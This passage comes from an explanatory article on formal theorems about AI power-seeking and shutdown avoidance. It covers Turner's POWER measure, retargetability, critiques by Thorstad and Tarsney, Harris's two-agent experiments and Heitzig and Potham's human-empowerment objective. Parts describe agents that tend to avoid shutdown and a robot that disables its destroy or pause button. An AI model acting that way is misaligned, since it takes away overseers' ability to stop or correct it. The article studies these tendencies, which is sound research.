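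The formula for delay implies that each step of waiting multiplies an agent's advantage, its POWER minus the mean reward, by γ. Halving this advantage takes about seven steps when γ is 0.9 and 173 steps when γ is 0.996.

Patience can also reduce an agent's POWER, even in worlds where some paths never reach a dead end. Suppose the agent can stay where it is or step into a second state that leads only back to the first. With uniform rewards, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. An impatient agent cares only about the next step, when it can be in whichever state is better, while a patient agent is also limited because it can never spend two steps in a row in the second state.

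The discount factor also affects which action is better for most goals. Suppose an agent can enter a room and stay there for ever, or go to a waiting area and choose between two other rooms on the next step. If rewards are uniformly distributed, waiting is better for a fraction 1/2 + γ/6 of goals.

| γ | Share of goals that favour waiting | POWER before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 50% | 0.667 |
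| 0.5 | 58% | 0.688 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 0.734 |
| 1 (limit) | 67% | 0.750 |

When γ is close to 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the first room and the waiting area, and each is equally likely to be higher. When γ is close to 1, it heads for the best of the three rooms, two of which are beyond the waiting area. The waiting area has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ, compared with 1/2 for the first room, but a very impatient agent has no general reason to go there.

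### Why the first theorems needed farsighted agents

The first title of the power paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, reflected this dependence on γ. "Farsighted" means that γ is close to 1. It describes how much the agent cares about later rewards, not how far ahead it can plan, since an optimal agent plans perfectly at any γ.

At lower values of γ, rewards along the way can matter more than the choices at the end. The action that most goals favour then depends on the layout of the world and the shape of the reward distribution, as in the example where skewed rewards made a dead end better than a path to two final states. As γ approaches 1, only the final outcomes matter. If rewards are IID and the agent can stay in any of these outcomes, each is equally likely to be the best, so counting them is enough to tell which action most goals favour.

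Turner accepted this restriction in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an explanation published after the first announcement was corrected. The theory still implied that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man and postpone the end of a Tic-Tac-Toe game, but only in the limit of farsightedness.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose an agent can enter one room immediately or walk through a corridor of ℓ states to reach three others. With uniform rewards, the share of goals that favour the corridor is 1/2 + γ^ℓ/4. As γ approaches 1, this share approaches 75%, however long the corridor is. But if the corridor has 1,000 states, an agent with a γ of 0.996 prefers it for only 50.5% of goals. The share doesn't reach 70% until γ is about 0.9998.

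### What average reward gains and loses

The theorem on keeping options open, from the final version of the power paper, holds at every γ but requires one set of futures to contain a step-by-step copy of the other. A corridor on only one side breaks this match. To compare options in such worlds, Turner and colleagues also considered average-optimal policies, which maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future.

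"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" describes each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Suppose an agent can either enter a single room or walk down a corridor to three rooms. The corridor's share is zero, so its length makes no difference. The three rooms then contain a copy of the single room, and for any goal, at least as many relabellings favour the three rooms as favour the single one. The theorem based on these long-run shares applies to many more worlds than the theorem that covers every discount rate γ, and it doesn't require IID rewards.

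The drawback is that average reward ignores any finite delay. An agent that wanders for a million steps before entering the best room is as optimal as one that goes straight there. The theorem therefore predicts where agents tend to end up, but little about how they get there. Turner and colleagues gave the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. Most goals don't make it best to stay there for ever, but the robot may still pass through. Permanent shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so avoiding it in the long run means never entering it.

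The average-reward results carry over only partly to agents that discount. Because POWER is continuous, an action that gives an agent strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question about which actions are optimal to future work.

They also acknowledged that irregular randomness can prevent an exact match between two sets of outcomes. If the ghosts in Pac-Man move randomly, for example, the player may be unable to guarantee a particular final position. Turner said on AXRP that he suspected a tiny change to one transition probability, such as 0.0001, would only slightly weaken the conclusion, but that he had not proved it.

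### Pac-Man with a single game-over screen

Turner and colleagues used Pac-Man to illustrate the average-reward results, keeping the game's rules but not its scoring. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays forever on a screen showing the final position. Dying immediately leads to one particular screen, while surviving lets the player still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore average-optimal for most goals, even though few of them resemble the usual score.

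Daniel Filan asked on AXRP what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same screen. If the player can't survive forever, every policy then has the same long-run average reward, which is the reward for that screen. Moving straight into a ghost is therefore as good as any other action, whatever the goal. If the player could avoid the ghosts indefinitely, repeated loops around the maze would also count as long-run outcomes, and the tendency to survive could return.

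Turner agreed that average-optimal agents need not prefer survival in this version, and that this makes them a bad model of how smart agents would behave. Turner suggested considering agents with a high γ below 1.

A simplified version shows how much this changes. Suppose Pac-Man can stay in whichever of three places it prefers for 1,000 steps, after which a ghost is certain to catch it. Surviving is better than dying immediately if the best of the three places has a higher reward than the game-over screen. With uniform rewards, this holds for three-quarters of goals at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Under average reward, the two choices are tied for every goal, because 1,000 steps don't affect an average over an unlimited future.

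The average benefit of being able to survive, measured in reward per step, is 0.3 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰). This is 0.29 when γ is 0.996 and 0.0003 when γ is 0.999999. The benefit shrinks gradually as γ approaches 1, but the share of goals that favour survival stays at three-quarters until γ reaches 1, when the preference vanishes. Average reward can therefore be a poor guide to agents that are very patient but still have γ below 1.

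Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed time from the Pac-Man example. They restated average-reward optimality as a choice between final outcomes. Their simplified game has three: dying to a nearby ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The count is then the same as for one room on the left and two on the right, so two-thirds of the relabellings of any goal favour one of the fruits. This version needs no discount factor, but it can't represent how long the player has to wait for the fruit. It assumes that the agent can tell the endings apart, so Filan's problem can't arise.

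## Objections to the definition and its successors, 2021–2026

POWER kept AUP's assumption that the agent pursues every goal perfectly, along with its random goals and discounting. An agent can come close to this in a gridworld with a few dozen states by trying every move many times, but it can't in larger worlds. Turner's example of a person facing a dozen soldiers had already shown how odd the results of this assumption can be.

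An appendix to the final version of the power paper offers a repair. It replaces optimal value with the value an agent obtains by following a given rule, pol, which turns each reward function into a policy:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^{\text{pol}(R)}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

If the rule always produces an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER. Suppose an eastern courtyard has two open gates, and a western one has one open gate and two gates with combination locks. Each gate leads to a place where the agent stays forever. With uniform rewards, a perfect agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the east and 3/4 in the west, because it opens the locks at the first attempt. An agent that never finds the combinations has 2/3 in the east and 1/2 in the west.

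The repaired measure agrees better with everyday judgement, but someone has to supply the rule. Ben Pace had pointed out in 2020 that it is hard to tell which solutions an imperfect agent would find.

### Decisions that a relabelling can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli took a different route and stopped measuring how well the agent does. They considered any process that takes a parameter θ and gives a probability for each outcome. The parameter might be a utility function, or the reward function that engineers use to train a system. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, and let *p*(*A* | θ) be the probability that the process selects an outcome in *A*. The process is retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single relabelling φ satisfies, for every θ,

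$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;p(B\mid\phi\theta)>p(A\mid\phi\theta)$$

As in the proof about the two doors, pairing each parameter with its relabelled version shows that, in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour *B* as favour *A*. This time, the argument doesn't require optimal play or a discount factor.

Suppose the rooms, one on the agent's left and two on its right, have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The agent chooses each room with a probability proportional to *e* to the power of reward/*T*, where a higher temperature *T* makes its choices more random.

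| Reward in the left room | Chance of going right, *T* = 0.1 | Chance of going right, *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 77% |

Each row covers two of the six ways to assign the rewards. The agent favours the right in four of the six at the lower temperature, as a perfect agent does, and in all six at the higher temperature. The tendency gets stronger as the goal has less influence on the agent's choices, and an agent with no goal that picks a room at random goes right two-thirds of the time.

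Picking a final outcome at random is different from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compared the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that moved at random would soon run into a ghost.

Their result covers every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, including minimising utility and accepting anything above a threshold. An agent that always goes left, whatever the parameter, is not retargetable. For the threshold rule in their Pac-Man example, they state that two-thirds of the relabellings favour the fruit, but their figures give one-third, with ties in the rest. The theorem still holds because it leaves out ties.

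If *n* relabellings redirect the process and never produce the same parameter twice, at least *n* times as many parameters favour *B* as favour *A*. For example, if going right offers 500 copies of the options on the left, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left. The result settled an earlier conjecture.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has five actions. Suppose only climbing down avoids death. If we relabel the rewards for the five actions, four times as many relabellings favour a fatal action as favour climbing down. If we relabel the rewards for later game screens, most relabellings favour climbing down, because the player must be alive to reach nearly all of those screens. The result depends on what the modeller chooses to relabel, much as the original theorems depended on how the modeller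 described the states.

The game also illustrates a link between retargetability and skill. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no reward function can redirect it to another. A more capable algorithm might train agents that can explore three more rooms and earn a fixed reward for each kind of item they hold at the end. If such an agent stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, which lies outside, so swapping the two rewards would send the agent out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that training would therefore produce more power-seeking as algorithms improve.

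The theorem now compares sets of outcomes instead of using average optimal value. But Turner and Tadepalli still define seeking power as moving to states with high average optimal value, and in this game they connect those states to larger sets of outcomes only informally.

### Turner's verdict on the 2019 post

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post that had announced the power paper. The note calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner argued that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

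The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal. In training, however, the learning algorithm uses reward to adjust a neural network, making actions that earned reward more likely in similar situations. The resulting network may not aim at reward at all. For example, a robot that earned reward for moving a crate to the side of a room might learn to repeat the moves that worked, even in a room where they have a different effect. Turner and Tadepalli had made the same point in a 2022 footnote.

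This objection weakens the inference from optimal policies to trained systems. Even if most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown, a system trained on one of them may not have learned such a policy. The objection also means we can't assume that a distribution over reward functions represents what the resulting agents want, though it may represent the rewards engineers are likely to write.

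The mathematics still holds, apart from the miscalculated share in the skewed example. The theorems still apply to a planner that searches for the highest-value plan under an explicit goal. For trained systems, the case now depends on retargetability. If changing the reward function reliably changes what a trained system ends up pursuing, a counting argument can still apply. Turner and Tadepalli thought this likely for advanced systems, by analogy with changing a person's reward circuitry, but they labelled it speculation.

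AUP is less exposed to the criticism, because no agent has to want its auxiliary goals.

### From useful to catastrophic

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) questioned the use of the mathematics in arguments about AI risk, without disputing the mathematics itself. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, began by arguing that Bostrom's thesis has a gap, because something can help with many goals without many agents being likely to pursue it. Money helps with almost anything, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

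The argument for an existential catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue something like power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The power paper proves results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and only conjectures that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

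Under the formal definition, an agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome can seek POWER by switching itself off, even though this disempowers nobody.

Thorstad then asked what it means to say that "most" relabellings favour an action. An agent acts on its own goal, not on relabelled versions of it. The count matters only if the designers could easily have produced one of the relabelled goals by mistake. That is a claim about how well people can design AI systems, and it needs separate evidence. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three-quarters of the ways to relabel the true moral values of these acts favour a harmful act, but this gives us no reason to expect even a moderately decent person to choose one.

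Thorstad also thought the models made agents both wise and foolish. The agents are capable enough to overpower humanity, yet the models use simple forms of reinforcement learning that leave little room for moral reasons. Existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so a model of a more capable system can't just assume that it lacks moral understanding or motivation.

Thorstad's most technical objection is a thought experiment about shutdown that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most relabellings favour going there. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all the dream states alike, but then the number of states no longer determines what the agent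 will do. The defender could instead accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could make dangerous agents harmless by building a Dreamland for them.

Turner's answer to the objection about a million copies of the same dead end also answers the first half of the dilemma. If the agent's goals assign the same reward to every sheep-counting state, Dreamland is a single option and most goals still favour avoiding it. The second half is weaker than it looks, because Dreamland would have to be enormous. Suppose a patient agent could choose among *N* final outcomes outside and *D* inside, with independent rewards. The share of goals that favour Dreamland is *D*/(*D* + *N*), so for 99% of goals to favour it, Dreamland would need 99 times as many distinct outcomes as the outside world. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish which differences between states will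 matter to an agent's goals.

Defenders can also reply that the theorems show that designers can't count on an agent to accept shutdown unless they know something about its goals, and were never meant to prove that a catastrophe will happen. Thorstad would accept a version of the claim about shutdown, but he considers it a much weaker conclusion, which is that designers should exercise some judgement.

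### Power without reinforcement learning

Christian Tarsney answered part of this criticism in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which does not use reinforcement learning. Tarsney's agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery (a probability for each outcome), and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Only final outcomes have utilities, so there is no discounting.

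Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function from any distribution that meets three conditions. Relabelling the outcomes must leave the distribution unchanged, every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

An agent's power in a position depends on which lotteries it can obtain there. If one position offers every lottery available in another and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first.

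A simple argument for survival uses Tarsney's assumption that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing as by being destroyed. Survival would then remove none of the agent's options. In the crate room, a quarter of goals favoured shutdown under POWER, but none would under Tarsney's assumption. The assumption fails if people treat an idle robot differently from one that is switched off, or if the agent cares about being off.

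Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so one set of lotteries rarely contains the other. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues did. Suppose going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. The first has probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the upward lottery with two outcomes swapped. The second has probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A random agent is equally likely to go up or down despite the extra lottery, because it attracts only agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have gone down without it.

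Tarsney then proved that no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents will prefer in every case. In the proof's four-outcome case, one position lets the agent remove an outcome of its choice and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The first and last rows of the table are Tarsney's cases, and the rows between them apply average optimal value to independent utilities.

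| How the agent's utilities are distributed | Expected utility of removing an outcome | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Independent, with high values more common | 0.753 | 0.741 |
| Independent and uniform | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Independent, with low values more common | 0.407 | 0.420 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

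An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that protects it against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the position with a better chance of the best. How average optimal value ranks the two positions therefore depends on the distribution chosen. Counting relabelled distributions doesn't settle the ranking, because relabelling leaves all five distributions unchanged.

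Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence has some truth to it, but may predict little in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more has serious drawbacks. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty and so would be attractive under almost any goal.

Thorstad could reply that random utilities again leave out everything designers do. Tarsney concedes that the paper gives no reason to think real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad and Tarsney disagree about how reliably people can give AI systems the goals they intend, and neither the theorems nor the objections to them measure that.

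Tarsney also left open when one agent's power comes at another's expense. It need not, since if several people are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza.

### Two agents on one board

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied this question by extending POWER to two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI. The program draws a reward function for each agent. The human agent learns the best policy for its reward function while the AI moves at random. The AI then learns the best policy for its own reward function while the human's policy stays fixed. The program repeats this for many pairs of reward functions and averages the value each agent obtains when both follow their learned policies.

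This order represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. It also avoids the problem that two agents responding optimally to each other can often settle into any of several equilibria, which leaves no single optimal value to average. The human's policy is no longer optimal once the AI has learned, so the human's POWER resembles the repaired measure in the power paper's appendix.

The main experiments used a three-by-three board. The agents could occupy the same cell, so there were 81 joint positions. Each agent's reward for each joint position was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of its rewards for the other positions.

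When the two agents had identical rewards, they had identical POWER. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI used its freedom of movement for their shared goal. When their rewards were unrelated, the human had less POWER in positions that gave the AI more options, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all joint positions was about −0.5. Harris then mixed identical and unrelated rewards, and found that the correlation between rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation in POWER rose to zero.

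Harris called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and considered it direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. However, neither agent could block the other, so the conflict must come from the rewards, which were drawn independently for each joint position. Each agent's reward therefore depended on where the other stood. If it had depended only on the agent's own cell, the other's position would not have affected its POWER, and the correlation would have been zero. The human also couldn't adapt to the AI, which probably exaggerates the human's loss of POWER.

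### Measuring what people can do

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) made people's power the quantity an AI should increase. They described their goals as a compromise between relative reachability and attainable utility. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived the form of a similar measure from axioms, though they chose its discounting for simplicity.

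In both papers, a goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and the person either attains it or doesn't. The 2026 version of a person's power, with the exponent that Heitzig and Potham recommend, is

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^2$$

where *C*_g(*s*) is the probability that the person attains goal *g* from state *s*, reduced for delay. A person who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ *k* bits of power. If the goals are the three crate positions and we ignore delay, someone who can move the crate has 1.58 bits when it is in the centre and 0 when it is stuck in the corner.

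Squaring the probabilities gives a higher value to choices with reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, gives zero bits, because the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1. Without the square, both choices would give one bit.

| Measure | Goals | Time preference | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | A random reward for every state | One discount factor, with any value | Optimal |
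| Harris | A uniform random reward for every joint position | One discount factor for both agents | The AI responds optimally to a human who learned without it |
| Heitzig and Potham, 2025 | A list of sets of states, all with equal weight | Separate factors for people and the AI, both 0.99 in the experiment | Habits and limited rationality |
| Heitzig and Potham, 2026 | A list that covers every state, all goals with equal weight | Separate factors, with no fixed values | Any model of how people act on their goals |

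The AI also needs a way to combine the power of different people, and Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that gives more weight to those with less. Reducing someone from one bit of power to none takes away their last choice between two options, and no gain for a person who already has at least one bit can make up for that loss.

In a 2025 experiment, a robot and a person shared a gridworld where a locked door blocked the person's path. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small level with one person.

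Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations is more mixed. The robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, because waiting preserves the person's choice. But if it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it considered itself very useful to people, it might disable the pause button too. Unlike AUP, the new objective doesn't penalize gains in the agent's own ability. A robot that does research for people might also gain more power than they do if it alone can understand some of the results.

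The choice of goals remains a problem. If the list of possible goals splits one goal into many nearly identical ones, people seem more powerful wherever they can attain that goal. Heitzig and Potham recognised in 2025 that treating every state as a goal would work badly as the description of the world became more detailed. They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. The AI would still not have to guess what any particular person wants, but its measure of power would depend on information about human goals, a dependence that Turner's random goals were meant to avoid.
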